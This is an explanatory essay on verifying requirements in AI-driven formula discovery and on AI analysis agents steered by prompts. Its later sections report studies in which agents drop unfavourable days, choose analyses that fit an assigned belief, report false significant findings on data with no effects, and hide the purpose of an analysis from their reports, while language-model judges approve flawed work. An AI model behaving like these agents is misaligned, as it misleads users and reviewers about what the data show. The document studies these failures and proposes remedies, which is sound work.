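Xiao and colleagues tested PG-SR on five problems from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. They measured each method's error on data from inside and outside the range used in the search, and divided the error by the variance of the data. PG-SR had the lowest error on every problem. The table shows the *E. coli* results, including versions of PG-SR with one component removed. All the methods except PySR used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

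| Method | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| PG-SR | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| PG-SR, violators discarded from the start | 0.0013 | 0.298 |
| PG-SR without the warm-up stage | 0.0057 | 0.051 |
| PG-SR without the refinement stage | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| LLM-SR | 0.0093 | 0.012 |
| PySR | 0.151 | 0.710 |

In the warm-up stage, the language model writes a first set of formulas based on a statistical analysis of the data. In the refinement stage, it revises the best formulas after studying where their errors are largest. Both stages help a lot, so PG-SR's lead over the other tools doesn't come from the checker alone. Adding the checker to other tools is a better test of its effect. PySR and LLM-SR both predicted better outside the range with the checker and the growing penalty added, though not as well as PG-SR.

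The second row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. In that version, the formulas left at the end should all have passed the checker. The best of them fitted the data inside the range as well as PG-SR's usual result, but its error outside the range was almost 190 times as large. Xiao and colleagues treat low error outside the range as a sign that a formula is scientifically consistent, but this result shows that a formula can fit the data, meet every listed requirement and still extrapolate badly.

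They also don't report how many formulas passed the checker, either during the search or at the end. Their figures are the best from several runs, so a user who runs the tool once should expect somewhat worse results.

Another experiment tested PG-SR with weak and wrong background knowledge. With weak knowledge (only that bacteria grow best at 37°C and pH 7), it did better than with none, but not as well as with the full list. With wrong knowledge (15°C and pH 4), it did about as well as with none. The researchers credit the gradual penalty, which lets the data keep some influence. This is reassuring for users who want accurate predictions, but the paper doesn't report whether the final formula met the wrong requirements or ignored them, which matters more to users who want the tool to follow instructions.

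The chemical reaction problem shows how much a checker can leave out. The true equation for the rate of change of a concentration $A$ is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -0.1899A^2 + \frac{0.4598A^2}{0.7498A^4 + 1}.$$

PG-SR's formula has the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\,h(A)}\,\bigl(0.4579 - 0.1417\,e^{A}\bigr),$$

where $h(A)$ is a stack of powers of $A$ raised to further powers of $A$, with five more fitted constants. The requirements for this problem included the correct equilibrium, the concentration at which change stops. Both equations give 1.173. Xiao and colleagues report that the formula fits the data and behaves correctly near equilibrium, but a chemist would struggle to explain its exponent. The list of requirements didn't include readability, so the checker didn't test for it.

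### How a checker errs

The simplest mistake is to test the wrong range. Consider the formula

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{1+p^2}$$

and the requirement that the curve never falls. A checker might calculate $f$ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The values rise at every step, from 0 to 0.5, so the formula passes. But $f(2) = 0.4$, which is lower than $f(1)$. The slope is

$$f'(p) = \frac{1-p^2}{(1+p^2)^2},$$

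which is positive below 1 and negative above it. A finer grid between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because the curve really does rise there.

Translating a sentence into code can also introduce mistakes. Xiao and colleagues print part of their *E. coli* checker as an illustration. The requirement is that growth is zero when there are no bacteria, but the code rejects a formula only if growth at that point is above one millionth. A formula such as $dB/dt = B - 1$ would pass this test, even though it predicts that an empty population shrinks below zero.

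The next line of the checker has a less obvious gap. It rejects a formula if growth is at least one millionth at a pH below 1 or above 13. The formula that PG-SR found for this dataset includes the factor

$$\left(1 - \frac{|\text{pH} - 7|}{6.42}\right)^{6.50}.$$

Above a pH of 13.42, the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to the power 6.5 has no real value. Python's numerical software typically represents this as "not a number", and any test of whether that is at least one millionth returns false. The checker therefore finds no violation, even though the formula has no answer at that pH. The researchers listed a requirement that rules out undefined values for the materials problem, but not for the *E. coli* problem.

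Errors like these are common even with a much newer language model. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate written requirements for robots that work alongside people into formal queries. The syntax was valid in 95.8% of the translations, but the meaning was right in only 77.8%. So nearly one translation in five would run but test for the wrong thing.

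A full run from sentence to test could do worse than that, because Tagliaferro and colleagues gave each stage correct input from the stage before. In the earlier stages, the model had to pick out the requirements from a longer description and decide which ones the software could test. It got 88.7% of those decisions right.

A developer can catch some translation errors by running the checker on formulas with known answers. For "never falls", these could include a straight rising line, a flat line, and $p/(1+p^2)$ over a range that extends past 1. If the flat line fails, the checker is testing for "always rises" instead of "never falls".

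### Sampling, algebra and proof

A checker that calculates a formula's value at selected points is quick and works for almost any formula. Any violation it finds is real, apart from rounding errors, but it can miss violations at other points. Interval arithmetic does not miss violations, but it often rejects valid formulas, as *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) explains.

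Computer algebra works on the formula itself. It would catch $p/(1+p^2)$ by calculating the slope and finding where it changes sign. But Fox and colleagues found that the standard monotonicity test in SymPy, the algebra software they used, rejected $x^3$, a curve that never falls but has zero slope at $x = 0$. So they wrote their own test, which finds every point where the slope is zero and then checks the intervals between them.

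Algebraic checks can also be slow, especially on long, unsimplified formulas. Fox and colleagues suggest that users who don't have time to check every candidate could run the search without constraints and check the results afterwards. This works only if at least one of the results satisfies the constraints.

For some kinds of model, a program called a solver can determine conclusively whether the model meets a requirement. Kumar applied one to models trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The models predict whether the ground at a site will spread sideways, based on groundwater depth, distance to an open edge such as a riverbank, slope and strength of shaking. One requirement is that a model must not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.

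The models add up the outputs of many decision trees and predict spreading if the total is above zero. In Kumar's simplified example with two trees, the first tree applies to sites with deep groundwater and contributes 0.05 if the shaking is strong and $-0.1$ if it is weak. The second contributes 0.2 within a kilometre of an open edge and $-0.3$ farther away. The solver searches for a combination that breaks the requirement and finds strong shaking near an edge, which gives $0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25$. If the second tree always contributed $-0.3$, the total could never exceed $-0.25$, so no combination would break the requirement and the solver would have proved that the model meets it.

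The real model has 100 trees, but each tree has a finite number of possible outputs, so the solver can cover every case. The solver found that this model, which Kumar had trained without constraints, broke all four requirements. For example, increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 times the strength of gravity, with everything else fixed, lowered the predicted risk.

Testing on the data would probably have missed some of these violations. One requirement concerns sites with weak shaking that are more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge, and only four of the 7,291 sites qualify. A grid of test points covers such regions better but grows quickly. Four inputs with 200 values each give 1.6 billion points, and violations can still fall between them. For example, one carefully constrained model narrowly broke the groundwater requirement, predicting a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003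 metres, three metres from an edge.

Proofs can be slow, but the structure of a model sometimes allows a faster one. The solver took 480 seconds to prove directly that one constrained model's risk never falls as shaking increases. Kumar then had it check each of the model's 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output ever falls, the sum of their outputs can't fall either. But a rise in one tree can offset a fall in another, so a tree that fails the check doesn't prove that the whole model fails.

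| Method | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling points | No violation at those points | A real violation |
| Interval arithmetic | The requirement holds over the whole range | A violation, or bounds that are too wide |
| Computer algebra | The requirement holds, if the test is correct | A violation, a flaw in the test or a timeout |
| Solver, for decision trees | The requirement holds over the whole range | A real violation, with an example |

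Formulas are harder for solvers to check than decision trees. If a formula uses only $+$, $-$, $\times$ and $\div$, a program can in principle always determine whether it decreases anywhere, though this may take too long. If formulas can also include sines over an unlimited range, no program can settle every case. *SEVerA* (2026) applies proof to symbolic regression. A language model writes formal conditions for the parts of a program, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then checks whether those conditions guarantee the user's constraints.

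A tool should therefore report both the result and how it checked the requirement, as ASPIRE does. ASPIRE checks formal requirements by algebra where it can and by sampling where it can't, and reports a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If sampling finds no violation, ASPIRE reports an inconclusive result, where many checkers would report a pass. By default, however, it can still recommend a formula unless it has demonstrated a violation, so a user who needs a guarantee has to check that the reported result is a proof.

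### When the true model breaks the requirement

PG-SR comes with a theoretical argument that checking requirements leads to better formulas. It starts from a standard result in statistics. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following limit holds for every formula in a set $\mathcal H$:

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} \le 2\lambda K + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$E_{\text{new}}$ is the formula's expected error on new data, $E_{\text{old}}$ is its error on the $N$ data points used in the search, and $\lambda$ and $M$ are constants that depend on the measure of error. $K$ is the Rademacher complexity of the set, a measure of how well its formulas can match pure noise. A set that matches noise easily is more likely to contain a formula that fits the data by luck.

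Let $\mathcal H_C$ be the formulas that pass the checker. They are a subset of $\mathcal H$, so they can't match noise any better than $\mathcal H$ can, and the bound becomes tighter or stays the same. Xiao and colleagues assume that the true formula is in $\mathcal H_C$. The inequality would hold for any restriction, but the assumption ensures that at least one good formula is left to find.

The bound also applies only to new data of the same kind as the old. It gives no guarantee outside the measured range, where the isobutane formula and many other pseudo-equations go wrong.

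The assumption is questionable even in PG-SR's own tests. The researchers require that *E. coli* growth be zero or negative at lethal temperatures. In the equation that generated the data, growth depends on the temperature $T$ through the factor

$$\frac{\tanh\bigl(k(T - x_0)\bigr)}{1 + c\,(T - x_{\text{decay}})^4}.$$

If $k$ and $c$ are positive, this factor is positive at every temperature above $x_0$, though it gets very small as the temperature rises. The true equation therefore predicts slight growth in boiling water. A biologist wouldn't care about such a tiny amount, but a solver that applied the written requirement exactly would reject the equation. The printed code allows growth below one millionth, so whether the true equation passes depends on its constants.

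Fox and colleagues' data on nitrogen and a catalyst provide a clearer case, because the accepted formula breaks the "never falls" requirement above the pressure at which the gas turns liquid. Most of PySR's formulas for these data (79% without penalties and 81% with them) passed the test that the accepted formula fails. No measurement lies above that pressure, so the error does not show that the requirement is wrong. The accepted formula rises at every pressure where the theory applies, so restricting the requirement to those pressures would solve the problem. Fox and colleagues recommend thinking carefully about where each constraint should hold, and warn that a wrong one can stop a search from finding anything outside the user's assumptions.

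If the measurements cover the region where a requirement is wrong, enforcing it should make the fit worse. A user can check by running the search with and without the requirement. But a worse fit doesn't prove that the requirement is wrong. When Kumar forced predicted risk to move in the expected direction for shaking, groundwater depth and distance, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. The requirement about shaking comes from soil mechanics, so Kumar accepts the lower accuracy as a consequence of physical consistency.

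Such a large drop suggests that the unconstrained model was using a real pattern in the data. A missing variable could have produced that pattern. If the most strongly shaken sites happened to have firmer soil, which isn't among the four inputs, stronger shaking would appear to lower the risk. The formula for credit risk could have a negative weight on debt-to-income for a similar reason. Either model might predict well for places or people like those in the data, but badly if the pattern changed. The user can see from the drop in accuracy that the requirement conflicts with the data, but someone who knows the subject has to work out why.

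### Programs for some requirements and a judge for the rest

Many instructions mix requirements that a program can test with others that it can't. A user might ask for a growth curve that never falls, has at most ten terms and makes sense to an ecologist. A program can test the slope and count the terms, but the last requirement needs judgement. Neuro-symbolic verification splits such an instruction up, sending the parts that can be coded to programs and the rest to a judge, a language model asked whether the output meets a requirement.

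Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system of this kind called NSVIF. A language model first breaks the instruction into separate requirements and writes a logical formula for how they combine, such as "A and B, or C". It then decides whether code can test each requirement. If so, it writes a Python program, and if not, it writes a short question for a judge. A solver combines the results into an overall verdict, and NSVIF reports which requirements failed.

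The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 met all their requirements and 429 broke at least one. The requirements included word count, keywords, topic and tone. The table compares NSVIF with three alternatives, all using GPT-4.1.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole instruction | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
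| Several judges that debate | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| Separate requirements, all judged by the language model | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

The single judge passed 347 of the 429 bad outputs, so its approval is almost no evidence that an output is good. Much of the improvement comes from splitting up the instruction and combining the answers with a solver, and the rest comes from using code for the individual tests. Code helps with word counts, for example, because a program counts the words, whereas GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number.

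Most of NSVIF's remaining errors came from the language model. In all 23 cases where NSVIF passed a bad output, the checking program was correct, but GPT-4.1 had altered the text while handing it over, and the altered version met the requirements. A discovery tool can avoid this by passing the formula from the search to the checker without having a language model copy it. NSVIF also failed 18 good outputs, 12 of them because the judge gave a wrong answer.

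The sorting step needs a capable language model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one requirement in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 instructions. In one case, it wrote code that tested whether a text was about education by looking for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF recognised only 24.5% of the good outputs. A discovery tool would make a similar mistake if it counted a formula's terms to test whether the formula makes sense to an ecologist. The test would run and give a clear result without checking what the user asked for.

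Specific verdicts also made it easier to fix a bad output. The researchers had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow. When NSVIF named the broken requirement and the reason, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine in fewer than five attempts. When told only that the output had failed, it didn't correct three of them in 15 attempts. This is a small test, and three of the four models in Kruthof's experiment didn't clearly improve after a similar warning. One difference is that NSVIF kept checking and returning the output until it passed, whereas Kruthof's models went on to the next request for improvement.

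NSVIF treats every requirement as something the output must satisfy, even when the user meant it as a preference. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for planning tasks such as trips and work schedules, in which the user writes each requirement in English and marks it as either a rule the plan must never break or a preference. Formal verification software checks the rules, and a judge assesses the preferences. In studies, general users and experts found the tool more useful with both categories and considered the strict rules especially important for reliable plans.

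How strict a requirement is doesn't determine whether a program can test it. A user might prefer a formula with fewer than ten terms but accept eleven, and a program can still count the terms. Another user might insist that every term correspond to a known biological process. Deciding whether a term qualifies takes knowledge of biology, so marking the requirement as a rule doesn't give a program a way to check it.

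## When the instruction asks for a particular result

A model that meets every requirement in the instruction can still mislead if one of those requirements decides the answer the user hoped to get from the data. A fit score gives little protection against this, because the tool calculates it using only the data, variables and outcome that the instruction leaves in. Even when the user doesn't ask for a particular result, a description of the data can steer the search towards a familiar answer, as the words "bird population" did with BoxLM's peregrine counts. Most of the evidence on requests for a particular answer comes from AI agents that test hypotheses by writing and running statistical code. Nobody has run the same experiments on tools that search for formulas.

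### Requirements and preferences

An instruction such as "Use at most ten terms" limits the form of a model but not what it finds, whereas "Show that the new drug works" specifies the finding in advance. One way to tell these two kinds of instruction apart is to ask whether the user could have justified the instruction before seeing any results, and would still keep it if the results had been the opposite.

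Some instructions pass this test and still determine part of the answer. A lender may have good reasons to require that estimated risk rise with the debt-to-income ratio, but can't cite the resulting formula as evidence that debt raises risk, because the search could only return formulas in which risk rises with that ratio. Similarly, if a microscopist requires a formula to include the duration of a voltage pulse, finding duration in the formula doesn't show that it matters.

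Instructions to clean data are harder to classify. Suppose a shop tests a new checkout page for a week, and the daily changes in sales are +3, +2, +4, +1, +3, +2 and −9 percent. The average change is +0.9 percent, and the p-value is about 0.6. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the page had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If the user asks the tool to drop implausible readings and the tool removes the last day, the average rises to +2.5 percent and the p-value falls to about 0.002.

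Dropping that day may be correct. If the payment system failed, the reading doesn't measure the page's effect. But the same rule would also have to remove a day when payments failed and the reading was +9. Someone can apply "Drop days on which payments failed" without looking at sales, whereas "Drop implausible readings" leaves the tool to decide what is implausible, and it could easily drop readings because they contradict the expected answer.

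*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes requests like this at Meta, where staff use an AI agent to analyse A/B tests. These tests compare versions of a product on randomly assigned groups of users. One person told the agent that the results would be significant without a certain date, and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Another asked whether the results were significant in any seven-day period. A four-week test contains 22 such periods, each with its own chance of a false positive.

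In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days, though Daley and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The language model only chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculates every number, but this design didn't prevent the problem because code can correctly calculate an average after the wrong day has been removed. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after seeing results, and extensions of a running test. Staff may explore the data freely when debugging, but the researchers say decisions to launch a product should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began.

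### Asking for support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much a request can change a conclusion by giving AI analysts the same data and hypothesis but different instructions. The study tested three hypotheses, each on its own dataset: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. The study fixed the quantity to estimate, but each analyst chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit.

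They tested every combination of the three datasets, four language models and five sets of instructions, or personas, in 4,946 runs. A separate language model, the auditor, read the full record of each run and excluded those with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong quantity, leaving 3,303.

| Persona | What the instruction added | Runs excluded by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
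| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Find the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | Maximise the support by any means | 57% |

The share of analysts who concluded that the data supported the hypothesis was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The negative and positive personas differed only modestly, so telling the analysts what result to expect affected their conclusions much less than telling them to search for that result.

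The auditor removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Even among the television analyses that passed, some estimates were positive and others negative. An auditor that examines one run at a time can catch a bad method, but it can't easily tell whether the analyst chose a reasonable method in advance or because it gave the best result. The confirmation-seeking instruction relied on this by suggesting that data processing be presented as standard quality control. Its example was trimming implausible values, a step that a careful user might also request.

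The auditor also didn't consistently catch a simple error, in which the analyst's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs, and the researchers corrected it with a program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

### Whether a stated belief is enough

Few users would tell a tool to maximise support by any means, but many would mention what they believe. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether mentioning a belief is enough to change an agent's conclusions. The title adapts a statistician's phrase for the many reasonable choices in an analysis, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Each persona they gave the agent stated a belief in one short paragraph and then told it to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions were whether immigration reduces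 support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

For each of the four questions, the researchers gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing one. Every agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the assigned belief. For the immigration question, 42 human teams had analysed the same surveys. The gap between the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with those views. A smaller gap between the two groups of agents remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship.

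The opposing groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. One difference was how they measured immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to find negative effects, while those that used the number arriving tended to find positive ones, and pro-immigration agents favoured the number arriving. The agents' final picks from their 100 models widened the gap further.

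Methodological review didn't reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31, though the reviewers often disagreed. They were judging whether each analysis was sound, but the agent could have picked a sound analysis from 100 because it suited a belief.

Two newer language models did not respond to beliefs in this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got similar results. A significant negative effect was reported by 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents, and a significant positive one by 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its assigned belief.

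The same newer models did respond to a different kind of request. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome, so any significant effect an agent reported was false. The prompt invited the agents to explore the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The table shows how often each agent reported a significant effect.

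| Agent | Significant results on data with no effects |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Such findings can easily arise by chance. If the 18 measurements were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. The measurements overlap, which lowers this figure, but an agent can also try subgroups and different control variables, which raises it. The prompt implies that there is an effect to find, although it doesn't specify which one and a user might not see it as a request for a particular answer. Asking a discovery tool for an interesting relationship would also imply that there is something to find.

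Users can't rely on the agent to refuse, either, because language models turn down only some requests to manipulate an analysis. On one real dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result and showed no sign of choosing its analysis to get a significant result, but on the simulated trials it reported false findings three-quarters of the time.

### When only the conclusion moves

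An instruction can also change what an agent concludes while its estimates stay about the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the immigration question, 20 times for each prompt. One prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 2 of 20 runs without this instruction and in 18 of 20 with it. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, reached that conclusion in 3 runs without the instruction and 5 with it.

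Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance what counts as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the confirmatory instruction, 12 plans had no such rule, up from 9, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended with a finding of support.

But from the counts, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support, compared with none of 11 before. The agent wrote these rules itself after reading the instruction. A rule would probably constrain the verdict better if the user wrote it first and a program applied it to the estimates.

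In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated changes of fact from changes of tone. They gave a language model a fixed summary of a study's statistics, so it could not choose the analysis. The four summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect explained by another variable (a confound), a large study with no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. Each came with four framings, which asked for a neutral description, complete honesty, harsh criticism or the strongest positive case. The model gave 30 responses to each combination, 480 in total.

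A judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. It recorded a factual shift if the conclusion was wrong, and a tone shift if the language was more positive or negative than the conclusion justified. Each cell gives the share of responses with a factual shift, then the share with a tone shift.

| Data | Neutral | Honest | Critical | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
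| Confound | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| Large study, no effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Study too small | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

When the model was told to be harsh about a real effect, it cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, for example by saying that the effects were suspiciously uniform. People who want an honest opinion often ask for harsh criticism, so this problem may be more common than the one caused by requests for good news.

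Asking for the strongest positive case from the small study made the answers wrong, but most of them erred by saying too confidently that there was no effect, when the data couldn't settle the matter. The 100% figure is therefore easy to misread as the rate of invented effects.

No framing produced a factual shift on the confounded data, possibly because the summary flagged the confound clearly. The experiment used only one summary for each pattern, so it can't show whether the same would hold for other confounded results. The neutral request produced the fewest factual errors overall. A user who wants to know whether a formula is plausible should probably ask what supports it and what counts against it, without requesting a verdict in either direction.

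### Fixing, disclosing and mapping the analysis

The most direct remedy is to decide on the analysis before anyone sees results. For a discovery tool, the user could write down the requirements, the rules for excluding data, the fit score and the result that would count against the idea. Bertran and colleagues tested a version of this on the football data. They gave AI analysts the published method of one human team and let them depart from it if they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the method left little room for the conclusion to vary.

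The drawback is that people use discovery tools when they don't yet know which model they need. A compromise is to test the chosen model on held-out data. This leaves less data for the search, and the test no longer offers protection if the user resumes the search after seeing the result.

Bertran and colleagues also recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Readers could then see an instruction to maximise support, which the analyst's report might not mention. The strongest persona in their study also told the analyst to keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report. Publishing the prompt is less helpful when its wording looks innocent, as in the request for a compelling finding. It also doesn't show how many times the user ran the tool before getting the published answer.

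A third option is to report the whole range of reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues pooled the immigration analyses by pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents and kept the 4,392 that passed review. They expressed each result as a z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which is significant above about 2 or below about −2. The middle 95% of results ran from −5.3 to 2.9, which would show a reader that the same data can yield a significant effect in either direction. The whole set cost about $100 to produce.

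To place a single result $t_0$ within such a range, Miao and colleagues define the m-value,

$$m = 2\min\bigl\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\bigr\},$$

where $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set. A small $m$ means that few reasonable analyses give a result so extreme. If only 1% of the analyses gave a result as low as the reported one, $m$ would be 0.02.

The m-value depends on who supplies the analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a more extreme persona would make extreme results look more typical, even if the data and the reported analysis stayed the same. The m-value can also miss selective reporting. In one of their tests, an agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate. Its m-value was an unremarkable 0.23 because the other agents' analyses included many similar results. If most of the analyses share a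 mistake, a correct one will be an outlier.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method that measures selection directly. It starts from a basic property of p-values. If there is no effect and the researcher has fixed the analysis in advance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is at or below any number $u$ with probability $u$. When an agent looks at the data first, it may choose an analysis more readily if the p-value is low. Among the analyses it reports, low p-values are then too common. Bayes' rule gives the true probability:

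$$\Pr(p \le u \mid \text{chosen}) = u \times \frac{\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid p \le u)}{\Pr(\text{chosen})}.$$

The fraction shows how much more likely the agent is to choose this analysis when it looks favourable. If the data don't affect the choice, the fraction is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

For a human researcher, nobody can measure this fraction, because a person who has seen the data can't start again without knowing it. An agent can. In one example, GPT-6-Luna received a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding that the agent could justify. It reported that the rise had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. The replay then worked as follows:

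1. The researchers saved the program that the agent had written for its chosen analysis.
2. They drew random subsamples of 150 restaurants, never including a restaurant twice in the same subsample, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour.
3. They ran the saved program on each subsample and sorted the subsamples into a favourable group, with p-values of 0.0252 or less, and an unfavourable group.
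4. They gave each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt, and recorded whether it chose the same analysis, meaning the same statistical model and hypothesis.
5. They compared how often it did so in the two groups.

The agent chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples ($a_1 = 12.6\%$) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones ($a_0 = 7.2\%$). The corrected p-value is

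$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0} = \frac{0.0252 \times 0.126}{0.0252 \times 0.126 + 0.9748 \times 0.072} \approx 0.043.$$

This is still below 0.05, but the number of replays limits its precision. Its uncertainty range extends to 0.052, so the finding no longer passes the researchers' more cautious test.

On the simulated trials with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, altered so that the treatment had no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. Both corrected rates are close to the 5% that a valid test allows.

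The correction also discards some real findings. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay detected it in 49.5%. With a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Fixing the analysis in advance is therefore better when the user knows what to test.

Agents sometimes correct for their own searches by counting the tests they ran and requiring stronger evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues found these corrections inconsistent. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In the simulated trials, agents always gave an uncorrected p-value for their main finding.

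Replay would be hard to apply to most discovery tools. It requires a p-value, which formula searches rarely report, and an agent that chooses the same analysis fairly often. In the simulated trials, 19 of 99 analyses never recurred in 640 replays, and a formula search might repeat itself even less because it can write the same curve in many forms. The method also assumes independent units, such as restaurants or patients, so it doesn't cover time series. It can also take many runs, as in the minimum-wage example, which took 3,000 replays.

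Finally, the guarantee holds only if the user wrote the prompt without seeing the results. A user who gets a disappointing answer, rewords the instruction and runs the tool again is also selecting among results, and replaying the last prompt won't correct for that.

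## Checking by language models and by people

No program can test whether a growth curve makes sense to an ecologist. A tool can ask a language model to judge, or the user can ask a human reviewer, but either may approve a growth model that breaks the requirement. Kruthof measured how often a language-model judge makes this kind of mistake in DriftBench. The language models tested there could restate the requirements of a research brief even when their proposals broke them.

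### What a judge misses

Four people rated 110 of the DriftBench proposals without knowing which model had written them. They labelled each requirement as satisfied, stretched or violated, and Kruthof took the median of three people's labels. An automated judge labelled the requirements of 78 of these proposals in the same way, which gives 486 items with both human and machine labels. The humans labelled 61 of these items as stretched or violated, and the judge labelled 26 that way. The humans labelled 27 items as violated. The judge labelled 21 of those 27 as satisfied, and it did not label any of the 486 as violated.

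The overall agreement rate would be high even though the judge missed most of the items that humans flagged. Humans flagged 61 of the 486 items, and the judge flagged 26. At best, all 26 were among the humans' 61. The judge would then have missed the other 35 but still agreed with the humans on 451 items, or 93%. A judge that approved every item would agree on 87%.

Scores for whole proposals have the same problem. In this table, a low score means that the judge saw at least one clear violation.

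| | Humans found a violation | Humans found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a low score | 5 | 2 |
| Judge cleared the proposal | 25 | 77 |

The judge was right about 82 of the 109 proposals (75%), but approving all of them would have been right about 79 (72%). Five of the seven proposals it flagged did contain violations, so its flags are worth following up. Its approval is weak evidence that a proposal is free of violations, since 25% of the proposals it cleared contained one, compared with 28% of all proposals.

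Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both sides flagged items at random, each at its own rate. Kruthof also compared the judge with simple programs that test numerical requirements, such as a budget cap. The judge and the programs agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks. But the programs flagged 0.5% of the items and the judge 3.9%, so random flagging at those rates would have produced agreement on $0.995 \times 0.961 + 0.005 \times 0.039$, or 95.6%. That makes $\kappa$ about 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

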